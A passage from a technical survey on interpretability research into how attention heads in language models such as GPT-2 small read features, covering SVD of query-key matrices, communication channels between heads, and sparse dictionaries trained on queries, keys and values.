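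None of the objections refutes the central point. Most show that the example works only if the animals' attributes rarely vary and the circuits read the whole animal direction.

### From a possible network to a trained one

The counterexample proves that the third assumption doesn't follow from the other two. The four-animal version can be constructed explicitly as a network. When that network has a reader for each animal and each attribute, no dictionary gives every reader a single edge.

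This example is compatible with sparse coding. The animals form a sparse dictionary of the kind that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* assumes, and theorems about recovering such a dictionary could apply to them. But the recovered dictionary would not include everything the circuits use.

Bushnaq conjectures that such networks are common. His "current dumb guess" is that linear representation mostly holds and that the first and third assumptions are both false. He reasons that language models seem to consist of many circuits, and he sees little that would make them share a basis. He gives no measurements from a trained model.

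For two circuits in a trained model to use different bases for the same activations, two families of directions must, among other things, both reconstruct the same part of the residual stream. Bushnaq identifies this as the core of his example, in which the animals' positions relative to one another are meaningful and circuits use that geometry. If the animals and the attributes occupied separate subspaces, one dictionary could include both.

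For two circuits to use different bases, some readers must also single out directions from one family and others from the second. Most linear readers determine only a subspace, not particular directions within it, so the evidence would have to come from neurons with thresholds, readers of a single direction, or attention scores for particular keys.

Finally, describing a circuit in the other circuit's basis must take many more edges than describing it in its own. A researcher could fix how accurately each reader's output must be reproduced, then count the edges each dictionary needs. The comparison should include a mixed dictionary and one optimised for all the readers together, since a third basis can sometimes work for readers that seem to need different ones. Finding different features in SAEs trained separately for each reader would be weak evidence, because SAE features also vary with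 the random starting point.

Moving the activation along the size axis could give more direct evidence. The size reader's output should change by the same amount for every animal, while an elephant neuron with a suitable threshold should stay at zero for a rabbit and change only slightly for an elephant. This would show that the two readers use different variables from the same vector, but showing that no single dictionary serves both would still require the edge count.

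Studying circuits individually might never reveal the problem. According to a comment on *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the hypothesis means that features are directions with a specific function, so any mechanism can be usefully decomposed into them. A mechanism that is hard to express this way would count against the hypothesis. In Bushnaq's network, each mechanism is easy to express with its own family of directions, and the difficulty appears only when one set of directions must be used for all of them.

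He suggests first decomposing the weights into simple circuits, then inferring the features from the directions those circuits read and write. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* develops this approach by splitting weight matrices into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one. The approach should find both families in the example. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that large dictionaries of activation features are now feasible but do not yet give a reliable inventory of a trained model's features. Without such an inventory, we can only guess how large the problem is in real models.

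## Do the readers in trained models use different parts of the residual stream?

Two circuits can divide up part of the residual stream differently only if both read that part. Researchers can study which parts circuits read in a trained model without first training a dictionary. A head's weights determine which subspace it reads, and recorded activations show which directions inside that subspace produce a given attention score.

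### How much overlap to expect by chance

In GPT-2 small, a head's query matrix reads from a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The overlap between two such subspaces is the average of 64 squared cosines. The first cosine is the largest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later cosine is the largest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. For two random subspaces, the expected overlap is 64/768, or about 8%.

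Comparisons between individual directions need other baselines. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, ignoring sign. However, the best-matched pair from two random 64-dimensional subspaces has a cosine of about 0.55, because it is chosen from all the directions in both subspaces. Reporting only the best match would therefore make any two heads appear to agree.

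These baselines treat all directions alike. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and heads may learn to read the directions that vary most. An overlap above 8% therefore doesn't prove that two heads use the same features.

A head also doesn't read its 64 dimensions equally well. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* gives condition numbers for the query and key matrices of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The condition number is the ratio of a matrix's strongest amplification to its weakest. All are below 1,000 and most are far lower, so a head responds to every dimension, but it may barely respond to some.

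Subspace overlap is uninformative for a whole MLP in GPT-2 small, because the MLP reads all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Comparing one neuron at a time is more useful. By chance, a neuron's input direction would have, on average, 8% of its squared length inside a given head's query subspace.

### Which directions carry an attention score

A head that reads 64 dimensions may use only a few of them on a given input. To find out which, researchers apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the head's QK matrix. This rewrites the matrix as a sum of 64 rank-one pieces:

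W_Q^T W_K = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + ... + σ_64 u_64 v_64^T

The attention score for the stream vectors x_q and x_k is then

score = Σ σ_i (u_i · x_q)(v_i · x_k)

The directions u_i are orthogonal to one another and lie in the query's read subspace. The directions v_i are likewise orthogonal and lie in the key's read subspace. Each singular value σ_i sets the strength of the pairing between u_i and v_i, and a term is large only if the first token's vector has a component along u_i and the second token's has one along v_i.

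As with any linear reader, the singular directions of W_Q alone mean little. If W_Q becomes MW_Q, for an invertible matrix M, W_K must become (M^−1)^T W_K to keep the head's scores the same, and the M's cancel in the QK matrix, W_Q^T W_K. Its singular directions are therefore unique, apart from signs, as long as no two singular values are equal.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) applied this method to GPT-2 small on 256 prompts for indirect object identification (IOI). A typical IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They studied cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token. For each score, they set aside the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less and counted the remaining terms. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 remained,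 and often only two or three. The counts were also small on 256 passages of general text.

The number of directions a head used depended on its function. Head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) attends to the previous token and mainly used one direction. Head 8.6, which helps the model avoid the repeated name, consistently used about six. Head 3.0 attends to earlier copies of the current token and used a broad set, as expected for a head that has to compare two tokens in every respect.

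The counting rule favours small counts. If the 64 terms were random numbers centred on zero and happened to have a positive total, the rule would usually count fewer than a dozen. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ran a control for this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They measured how unevenly the terms contributed to attention in the heads that Pythia-160M uses for IOI, then repeated the measurement after randomly rotating the singular directions, which leaves the singular values unchanged. Over training, a few of the real directions came to dominate, but this did not happen with the rotated ones. One to four directions were typically enough to explain a head's preference for one token over the others, although in some heads the contributions were not strongly concentrated.

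They also used theory and a toy model to study when a singular direction matches a feature. Suppose a head should attend whenever the query token contains feature x and the key token contains feature y. After training, its QK matrix has a single piece, and the query-side direction is proportional to Σ^−1 x, where Σ is the sum of f f^T over the features f that occur in query tokens. If the features are spread evenly through the space, this direction is x. Otherwise, it turns away from features that could trigger the head by mistake.

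For example, suppose the head detects the feature (1, 0). If the only other feature is (0, 1), the head reads along (1, 0). If the other feature is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the head reads along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to that feature. Two readers could therefore detect the same feature along directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.8, if the feature occurs alongside different features in the tokens that each one reads.

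Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, extended SVD to the OV matrices and MLP weights of GPT-2 small. They trained a mask that multiplied each singular direction by a number between 0 and 1, with penalties for keeping many directions and for changing the model's output. For IOI, about 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. For a task about completing a range of years, the mask kept about 5% of the directions, but its exact-match score was only 0.33, so keeping so few directions hurt performance. Singular directions may also be the wrong unit for an MLP's input weights, because the nonlinearity acts separately along each neuron's own input direction.

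### Tracing what earlier components write

Once researchers know which directions a head reads, they can look for earlier components that write along them. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) did this for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that were already known to interact. They called the shared directions "communication channels", a term from Elhage and colleagues.

They measured each connection with a composition score. This multiplies the matrix through which the earlier head writes by the matrix through which the later head reads, then divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. Random directions would give a score of about 0.04. The scores for whole heads were too noisy to identify the known pairs, but individual SVD pieces stood out. Head 9.9 copies the correct name, and one of the 64 pieces of head 8.6 had a score with it five standard deviations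 above that of the average piece.

Removing the highest-scoring piece from a head that suppresses the repeated name reduced head 9.9's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14% for three of the four heads. Rescaling a single piece of head 8.10 switched head 9.9's attention between the first and second names in the prompt, regardless of which was correct, so the channel carries a position and not a particular name. The researchers found channels of one or two dimensions into queries and values, but not into keys.

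*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) defines the search precisely, as a problem called attention-causal communication (ACC). Given a head that attends from one token to another, the goal is to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written into that subspace. The method takes the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, then finds the fewest singular terms that add up to this difference.

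Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a refined version, ACC++. ACC chose the components and the directions separately, but ACC++ treats each combination of one component and one direction as a candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after softmax, then removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the components that sent the signals produces a graph for one prompt. On IOI, the graphs were much smaller than those from ACC:

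| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most signals in the ACC++ graphs used only one singular direction, both for IOI and for two other tasks, one on gendered pronouns and one on completing years. The researchers also asked a language model to describe the IOI signals and tested whether each description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

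The threshold test covers only one head's attention at a time, so a signal can pass it without affecting the model's answer. The researchers tested the effect on the answer separately on IOI and found that removing signals often had a measurable effect, even though it hardly changed the residual stream vector (the cosine between the vectors before and after was close to 0.99).

### Do different heads read the same directions?

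Some readers use different parts of the residual stream, but Franco and colleagues report that certain singular vectors, which correspond to what the work on ACC calls control signals, are nearly identical across several heads. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella link these signals to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention when a head has nothing useful to move. The signal is in the token that receives the attention in GPT-2, and in the token that attends in Gemma-2 2B.

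Ahmad and colleagues found a similar case. The strongest direction of head 9.6 responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of a prompt as to later tokens, and the strongest direction of head 10.0 behaves the same way. They compared how the two directions respond to tokens, but not the directions themselves.

Merullo and colleagues used head 9.9 as their only example of a head that copies names, but they note that choosing another made little difference. This suggests that several such heads read the same channel.

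Interventions can also show whether readers share a signal. In their 2024 experiments, Franco and Crovella removed a signal either from an earlier head's output, so that every later component lost it, or only from the input to one later head. Removing it from the output sometimes had the larger effect, and they suggest that several paths were using the signal. In other cases, removing it from the single input had the larger effect, presumably because later components altered the signal when it was removed from the output.

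All this evidence of sharing comes from heads that do similar jobs. Bushnaq's conjecture concerns circuits with different jobs, such as looking up facts about elephants and judging size, so these results don't count strongly against it.

### Separate subspaces and conflicting bases

Two heads can read different directions without needing different dictionaries, because each may use different elements of the same one. Suppose the stream has four dimensions and one head's query matrix has singular directions along axes 1 and 2. The table compares this head with three possible second heads.

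| Second head's query directions | Overlap with first head | Does one basis suit both? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axes 3 and 4 | 0 | Yes, the four axes |
| Axes 1 and 2 | 1 | Yes, axes 1 and 2 |
| The two diagonals between axes 1 and 2 | 1 | No |

With the diagonal head, the two heads would need only two edges each, four in total, if each could use its own directions. Any shared dictionary for that plane needs at least six, because each of its elements has an edge to at least three of the four read directions. The second and third rows have the same overlap, so a researcher who measured only subspaces could not tell harmony from conflict.

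Low overlap between two heads' read subspaces is evidence against conflict between them. If the subspaces share no direction, the heads' read directions are linearly independent, so one basis can serve both. Conflict can still appear in a larger group, where comparing readers two at a time would miss it. In the four-animal example, no two readers read the same line, but the elephant reader's line lies within the space that the three attribute readers span together.

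In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 reads different signals on different IOI prompts, but these signals all lie along the head's own singular directions, so a single list of 64 directions covers them. ACC++ produced two distinct groups of IOI graphs, depending on whether the correct name came before or after the repeated one. The combined signals into the head's query had a negative cosine between typical graphs of the two groups. When the correct name came second, the head relied on a signal that the language model described as marking the second item in a pair. When it came first, the signals were more general cues about sentence structure.

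The multilingual results have the same limitation. Franco and colleagues traced IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the model mGPT, and found that the languages shared components but often differed in their signals. One head could be using different elements of the same list for different languages.

Two heads would conflict if they read largely the same subspace but each needed its own directions within it. To test this, a researcher could take prompts where both heads attend strongly and count the terms needed to reproduce each head's score within the shared part of the subspace, first using the head's own singular directions and then using the other head's. If the heads conflict, each score would take few terms in the head's own directions and many in the other's. Each head's singular values within the shared part must also be clearly different from one another, because when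 they are equal, the singular directions can be rotated freely without changing the head's scores.

Two complications could produce false conflicts. First, heads may read one feature along different directions because they must ignore different alternatives, as in the example with the feature (0.6, 0.8). Second, Pythia and Gemma encode position by rotating queries and keys. The rotation changes the direction a head reads from one position to another, but not its read subspace, so a comparison has to account for position.

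Studies of singular vectors have not established how common such conflicts are. Franco and colleagues studied one head at a time and list as an open question how a real model's heads divide features among their singular vectors. Ahmad and colleagues analysed heads and MLPs in the same model but treated each matrix separately, which they acknowledge could hide interactions between components. The evidence so far shows that many attention scores depend on a few directions and that some heads share theirs, but not whether heads that read the same subspace divide it differently.

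## What features appear when queries and keys are decomposed separately?

Singular value decomposition gives each head in GPT-2 small at most 64 orthogonal directions on the query side and 64 on the key side. If features are sparse, a head may distinguish more than 64 on each side. Some researchers have therefore trained separate sparse dictionaries for queries and keys. Because both dictionaries describe the same residual stream, the researchers can also check whether the two sides need different features.

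### Why an ordinary SAE is a poor fit

An SAE trained on a head's queries minimises the squared error in the query vector. But a query affects attention only through its dot products with keys. If the SAE makes an error e in the query, the score for a token with key k changes by e · k, so a small error can change the scores more than a large one, which has no effect if it is orthogonal to the keys.

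For example, suppose a head gives three tokens the keys (3, 2), (0, 2) and (−1, 2), and the query is (2, 6). The table compares the true query with two imperfect reconstructions of it and omits the scaling constant.

| Query | Squared error | Scores | Attention on the first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 6), the original | 0 | 18, 12, 10 | 99.7% |
| (2, 0) | 36 | 6, 0, −2 | 99.7% |
| (0, 6) | 4 | 12, 12, 12 | 33.3% |

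SAE training would favor (0, 6) because its error is nine times smaller, even though it makes the head attend equally to all three tokens. The second coordinate adds 12 to every score, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

The softmax also removes most differences among low scores. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*) call variation that doesn't affect the attention pattern "attention-irrelevant variance". They expect a lot of it, because the residual stream carries information meant for other layers. Unless that information lies in the null space of every head in the layer, it changes the queries and keys, and an SAE must use some of its elements to reproduce the change.

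Even perfect dictionaries of query and key features wouldn't explain attention, because they don't show which query features respond to which key features.

Farrell, in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, trained ordinary SAEs on the queries and keys of single heads. One was an induction head in a small two-layer model. Induction heads continue repeated text by attending from a token to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of it. This head's query features were mostly of the form "this token is X" and its key features of the form "this token follows X".

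On the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", the model assigned a probability of 0.89 to "urs", the next piece of the name. The probability was 0.88 when the model used the SAEs' queries and keys. About 90 key features were active on a typical token. Removing only the feature for "this token follows D" lowered the probability to 0.008, while keeping only that feature gave 0.78. Nearly all the other active features therefore described variation that hardly mattered for this prediction.

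The same method worked less well on an induction head in GPT-2 small. On the same prompt, the head's attention to the right token fell from 0.63 to 0.13 when it used the SAEs' output.

### Training two dictionaries on the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey trained their decomposition to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the exact queries and keys. This seems to be the first attempt to do so. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, but their features came from dictionaries for the residual stream as a whole.

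The method has two stages. In the first, two sparse networks each take the layer-normalised residual stream at one layer as input. One outputs the queries of all 12 heads and the other outputs the keys of all 12 heads, which is 12 × 64 = 768 numbers each. The networks are called transcoders because their output differs from their input. Each has 2,400 hidden elements. The stream direction that activates an element is called a query feature in the first network and a key feature in the second.

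The training loss contains three terms that each compare an attention pattern with the model's true pattern. They use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match.

| Queries | Keys | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstructed | Reconstructed | Match the pattern using both dictionaries |
| Original | Reconstructed | Tie the keys to the model's own coordinates |
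| Reconstructed | Original | Tie the queries to the model's own coordinates |

With only the first comparison, the dictionaries could rotate all queries and keys together, since this changes no dot product. The other two comparisons prevent this rotation because a rotated key gives wrong scores with an original query. They also make early training more stable.

A further penalty is the sum of the square roots of the elements' activations. It equals 1 for one element with activation 1 and 2 for four elements with activation 0.25 each, so training favours a few strong elements over many weak ones.

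The second stage identifies which features interact. Multiplying the two dictionaries' output weights gives a table with an entry for every combination of query feature, key feature and head. Each entry is the amount the pair adds to that head's score when both features are active at strength 1. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, the table has about 69 million entries.

An entry can be large without being important, because features differ in how strongly they usually activate, and some pairs never occur together in the right order. The model may even give such pairs similar directions to save space, since they will never interfere. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore trained a mask that multiplies each entry by its own number, which starts at 1. The loss again compared the resulting pattern with the true one, and a penalty pushed the mask towards zero.

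They applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Between 14 and 20 elements were active per token in each dictionary, and the mask removed more than 99.9% of the entries, leaving 25,000 to 51,000. Replacing the true attention pattern with the reconstructed one recovered almost all of the performance the model lost when they removed the pattern. That is a lenient baseline since, as they note, removing the pattern harms the model less than removing other components does.

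The 99.9% figure also makes the table look sparser than it is. Most of the 2,400 elements in each dictionary never activated, and combinations involving these dead elements make up about 98 to 99% of the table. Among the live features, the mask removed 80 to 90% of entries.

The benefit of ignoring irrelevant variance is clearer in the size of the dictionaries. In early runs with an ordinary squared-error loss, Wynroe needed around 16,000 elements to reproduce the pattern about as well, though he spent little time tuning those runs.

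### Dead features and dense features

Every layer had more live key features than live query features. Dividing the reported L0 range by the number of live features gives the share of tokens on which an average feature was active.

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Tokens that activate an average query feature | Tokens that activate an average key feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
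| 2 | 144 | 524 | 10–14% | 3–4% |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 9–13% | 5–8% |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 5–7% | 3–4% |

Wynroe and Sharkey think the small number of live features is partly evidence that attention in one layer depends on few features compared with how many the residual stream can hold. The number stayed similar when they changed the dictionary size and learning rate, which usually affect it considerably. But they also suspect their training was suboptimal, because they did not use resampling, which restarts dead dictionary elements during training.

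Resampling might not have helped much. Farrell often had about 85% dead features on attention heads in GPT-2 small, even with ordinary SAEs, and where resampling failed, the restarted features quickly died again. In smaller models, close to 100% of features could stay alive. So the cause may lie in GPT-2 small's attention heads or in training SAEs on them, not only in the loss on the attention pattern.

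The live features were much denser than those of residual-stream SAEs for the same layers. Dense features could interfere with each other, because superposition depends on sparsity. The dictionaries have fewer live query features than the stream has dimensions, so these features could in principle have separate directions in the stream. Interference is a greater concern inside each head, which has only 64 dimensions.

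One very dense query feature was hard to interpret from the examples that activated it most strongly, but its interactions with key features made it clearer. One of its strongest interactions was with a key feature active only on the marker at the start of the text. That marker is a common attention sink, so a feature that sends attention there would need to be active on many tokens. Wynroe and Sharkey still could not explain many features and pairs.

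Other pairs of query and key features were easier to interpret. Layer 10 has two heads known from indirect object identification: head 10.0, which copies names, and head 10.7, which suppresses copying. In both heads, the most active pair had a key feature that responds to names and a query feature that responds to prepositions and conjunctions, which a name may follow. A second query feature, which responded to titles that a name should follow, also directed attention to the name key feature. Head 10.0 responded more strongly to some of these query features than to others, so heads that seem redundant may specialise in looking up names in different contexts.

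Another pair in layer 10 linked a query feature for months to a key feature for numbers, which could help the model complete a date. In both cases, the key feature describes what a token contains and the query feature describes what would be useful next.

### Giving each query feature one key feature

Wynroe and Sharkey allowed any query feature to interact with any key feature, then removed most of the combinations. Researchers at Anthropic tried a stricter format, which they call QK diagonalisation. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, use separate encoders for a head's queries and keys and let query feature i interact only with key feature i. The score is then

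score = a_1(q) b_1(k) + a_2(q) b_2(k) + ...

where a_i(q) is the strength of query feature i and b_i(k) is the strength of key feature i. This is the rank-one version. In the high-rank version, each feature has several numbers on each side, and the model multiplies the two sides with a dot product.

A head's singular value decomposition already gives the exact attention score as a sum of rank-one terms, but usually all of the terms are non-zero. A learned decomposition is useful only if far fewer terms are active on a given pair of tokens. Training therefore penalised activity on the query side, the key side and in their products, along with the squared error in the attention pattern after softmax.

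Jermyn and colleagues had trouble finding a rank-one setup that was both sparse (an L0 far below the head's dimension) and accurate (a normalised squared error of about 0.25 or lower). The 0.25 was a target, so it doesn't show how low the error could go. It is also a lenient target, since under the usual normalisation it leaves a quarter of the pattern's variation unexplained.

In almost every variation tested, roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the net effect on attention scores, whatever the total number of features. When training used a single head, the other features were usually dead or almost never active. When it used all of a layer's heads together, without restricting the signs, the other features were active but cancelled out, with half adding to the scores and half subtracting from them. Adding features normally reduces an SAE's error at a given L0, but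 it did not do so here.

The induction features were often interpretable and matched more abstract properties than token identity. Some matched surnames, others matched syllables in words starting with C or K, and others matched words for directions.

Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the rank-one format is the cause, though they don't rule out a training problem, and they presented all of this as preliminary. The format suits induction, which can use one pair for each thing to match, but it is less suited to matching a continuous quantity. Suppose a head should attend when an angle α at one token is close to an angle β at another. A natural score is cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β. The rank-one format has to split this into two pairs, and neither alone shows whether the angles match. The high-rank format can treat it as one feature with two numbers on each side.

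QK diagonalisation can't test whether keys need more features than queries. It pairs each query feature with exactly one key feature, so both sides always have the same number. If two query features both need the name key feature, as in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, training must learn it twice.

Other work gives some support to the suspicion about rank. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces a model's heads with many sparse units that each move information along a single dimension. For practical reasons, it uses more than one dimension to compute where each unit attends, and it suggests that this part of attention may be multidimensional. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead decomposes the weights, splitting W_Q and W_K into rank-one subcomponents. It treats the QK circuit as all the pairings between query and key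 subcomponents, so one key subcomponent can pair with several query subcomponents.

### Isolating one feature at a time

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) decompose queries and keys without training a dictionary. A researcher first chooses a feature that may cause a head to attend, such as a match in category between a question and an item. The method then finds the parts of the query and key that carry this feature.

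For each query q, the researcher collects keys k for which the feature matches and keys for which it does not, keeping everything else the same. Averaging the matrix q k^T over each group gives C⁺ and C⁻. The contrastive covariance is their difference:

ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1, and the first coordinate holds the feature of interest. In matching pairs, the product of the first coordinates is always 1, and in non-matching pairs it is always −1. The second coordinates have the same average product, c, in both groups. If the two coordinates are independent and average zero, then

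C⁺ = [1, 0; 0, c]

C⁻ = [−1, 0; 0, c]

ΔC = [2, 0; 0, 0]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The second coordinate has cancelled, leaving a matrix of rank one that picks out the first coordinate on both sides.

In general, the singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the feature's directions among queries and among keys separately. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's rank as the number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the sum of their squares.

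They tested this on a single attention head trained to find the right item among 16. Each item had a label and two hidden variables, each made of 2 to 12 independent numbers. A separate selector vector carried the same two variables as the correct item, but embedded along different directions. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered their ranks. In one case, the variable was a list of three signs, and the recovered subspace contained the eight corners of a cube, as expected. Swapping the two variables' coordinates between the keys of two items moved all the attention from one item to the other. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention.

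When the two variables together had more numbers than the head had dimensions, the head stored them in superposition, and the method no longer recovered the right ranks. The test also showed that a head may not use the features researchers define. When it had enough dimensions, the trained head treated the separate numbers within one continuous variable as independent features, although the researchers had defined the whole variable as a single feature.

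Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. The contrastive covariance had rank one for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), giving a five-dimensional subspace. Queries for a category and keys for items in it lined up in this subspace, apart from one overall direction that separated queries from keys. Swapping the keys' coordinates in the subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention from one category to another, so other features also contribute.

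The other case was binding, or keeping track of which things belong together. The prompts listed nine objects in labelled boxes, then asked which box held one of them. A model can find the answer from the object's position in the list or from its identity. The position feature usually had rank 2 or 3, and the identity feature had rank 9 or 10. Changing either one moved some attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. Neither feature would fit into a single rank-one pair, which again suggests that the rank-one format is too restrictive.

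The method finds only features that a researcher thought to test, so these results are not a complete list of what a head reads. It also tests for the same variable in queries and keys, so it could not show that the two need different variables.

### Do queries and keys use different features?

Queries and keys often use different variables. In an induction head, a token's query depends on what the token is, and its key depends on which token came before it. The head computes both from the token's activation vector, so that vector contains both facts. Farrell found a similar difference in head 9.9 of GPT-2 small. On one prompt, the strongest key feature on "Mary" responded to first names, while the strongest query feature on the last token seemed to respond to whether names had appeared earlier.

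The difference in the number of features is less convincing. Wynroe and Sharkey found more live key features than query features in every layer of GPT-2 small, but Farrell found the reverse in a two-layer model's induction head, with 1,050 live query features and 215 live key features. The sparsity penalty in that head was ten times higher for keys. In another head, where both sides had the same penalty and 256 available features, 250 query features and all 256 key features survived. The two studies also used different models and losses, so Farrell's counts don't refute the asymmetry in GPT-2 small, but they show how much the settings affect the number of live features.

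The loss on the attention pattern may also create an asymmetry between queries and keys. An error in a token's query affects only where that token attends, while an error in its key affects the scores of every later token. Training therefore puts more pressure on keys to be precise, which may keep more key features alive. This would partly reflect how attention works, since the same pressure applies when a model learns its own keys.

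Wynroe and Sharkey also did not compare the directions in their two dictionaries. Because SAE features vary with the random initialization, a query dictionary and a key dictionary would probably differ even if both were trained for the same reader. A fair test would be to train several dictionaries for each side with the same penalty, then check whether query dictionaries differ more from key dictionaries than from each other. There seems to be no published replication of the asymmetry, with or without this control. Much of the later work either takes both sides' features from one shared dictionary, as Kamath and colleagues do, or decomposes the weights.

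Even if queries and keys read different features, they could share a dictionary. One dictionary can contain both "this token is D" and "this token follows Mr", with the query reading one and the key reading the other. The animal and attribute example caused a conflict because its readers had more read directions than the subspace had dimensions. In Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionaries, the live query and key features total 668 in layer 2, 413 in layer 6 and 736 in layer 10, all below the stream's 768 dimensions. Unless some of these directions are linearly dependent on others, a single basis could give each feature its own element.

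That basis might be impractical, because nearly dependent directions require very large weights. It would also cover only one layer's queries and keys, leaving out the values, the MLPs and every later layer. But within a single layer's attention pattern, the evidence so far is consistent with queries and keys using different features from a compatible set. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did find in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that rules built from a shared dictionary predicted GPT-2 small's heads less well in later layers, but they suggest the dictionary itself may be the cause.

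## Do values need the same features as queries and keys?

In the Dursley example, the induction head finds the right token through a key that carries "this token follows D". To predict "urs", it must then copy that token's identity, so the value has to carry "this token is urs". Where a head attends and what it copies therefore seem to depend on different features.

Listing the value features is harder than this example suggests, because a head's values determine only a subspace, not particular directions within it. Researchers who report individual value features have to choose the directions by some other criterion, usually sparsity. Squared error is at least better suited to values than to queries, because W_O generally carries an error in any direction of the value into the residual stream.

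### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

In early work, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on each head's attention-weighted sum of values, before W_O, concatenated across all the heads in a layer. This SAE can represent a feature that several heads produce together as one dictionary element. Each element has a section for each head, and the norm of that section indicates how much the head contributes.

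Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, the average number of active elements per token ranged from 3 to 21. Replacing the true outputs with the SAE's version recovered 76 to 99% of the performance that the model lost when the researchers set the outputs to zero. They judged about 80% of the sampled features interpretable. One feature was active on the second X in texts of the form "X board ... X", where the model should predict "board".

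That feature describes the result after a query matched a key at the earlier "board" and the value there supplied the word. Kissane and colleagues had to hold the attention weights fixed to trace the feature back to the token that supplied it, so their method shows where the copied information came from but not which features made the head attend there. Jermyn and colleagues also tried such SAEs and noted the same limit. They added that the SAEs' elements can't be assigned to fixed heads, because the heads' contributions vary from prompt to prompt.

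The number of features such an SAE finds depends heavily on its starting point. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that attention outputs vary mainly within a subspace with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Random starting directions point partly outside this subspace, and 87% of the elements in a million-element SAE on Llama-3.1-8B ended up dead. Starting the directions inside the subspace and using a different optimiser cut this to below 1%. The dead query and key features in GPT-2 small may have a similar cause, but Wang and colleagues measured only outputs, not queries or keys.

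### One dictionary for the values of two layers

Jermyn and colleagues also trained SAEs on the values themselves, before attention mixes them across tokens. In an 18-layer model, they trained one SAE on the joined values of all heads in layer 4, one on those in layer 10, and one on both layers together.

The joint SAE would need as many active elements as the two separate SAEs combined if the two layers used unrelated value features, and about half as many if every active feature occurred in both layers. At the same normalised error, it needed roughly half as many over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

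The joint SAE's true advantage may be smaller, because its error was compared with the sum of the separate pair's two errors divided by √2. If normalised error is, as usual, a share of the total variance, the fair comparison for two layers of equal variance is with the average of the two errors. Two errors of 0.2 should then count as 0.2, but the √2 rule gives 0.28, which favours the joint SAE.

Some sharing is also expected because the stream is a running sum, so the two layers compute their values from related vectors, and because the researchers chose the layers with the clearest induction heads, which do similar jobs. The experiment shows that value readers in different layers can share a dictionary when their heads do similar jobs, but it did not include queries or keys.

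### Features that include their own movement

A value SAE treats a token that no head attends to in the same way as one that many heads attend to. Jermyn and colleagues therefore built multi-token transcoders (MTCs), whose features record both what moves and how it moves. An MTC takes the residual stream at every token and predicts the layer's attention output in three steps:

1. An encoder like an SAE's computes the strength a_i(x_j) of each feature i at each token j.
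2. Each feature has one weight per head, and together these form its head loading vector. The MTC uses them to mix the real heads' attention patterns into a single pattern for that feature, then moves the feature's strength along this pattern.
3. A decoder adds the feature's output direction at the destination, scaled by the strength that arrived.

The predicted output at token t is

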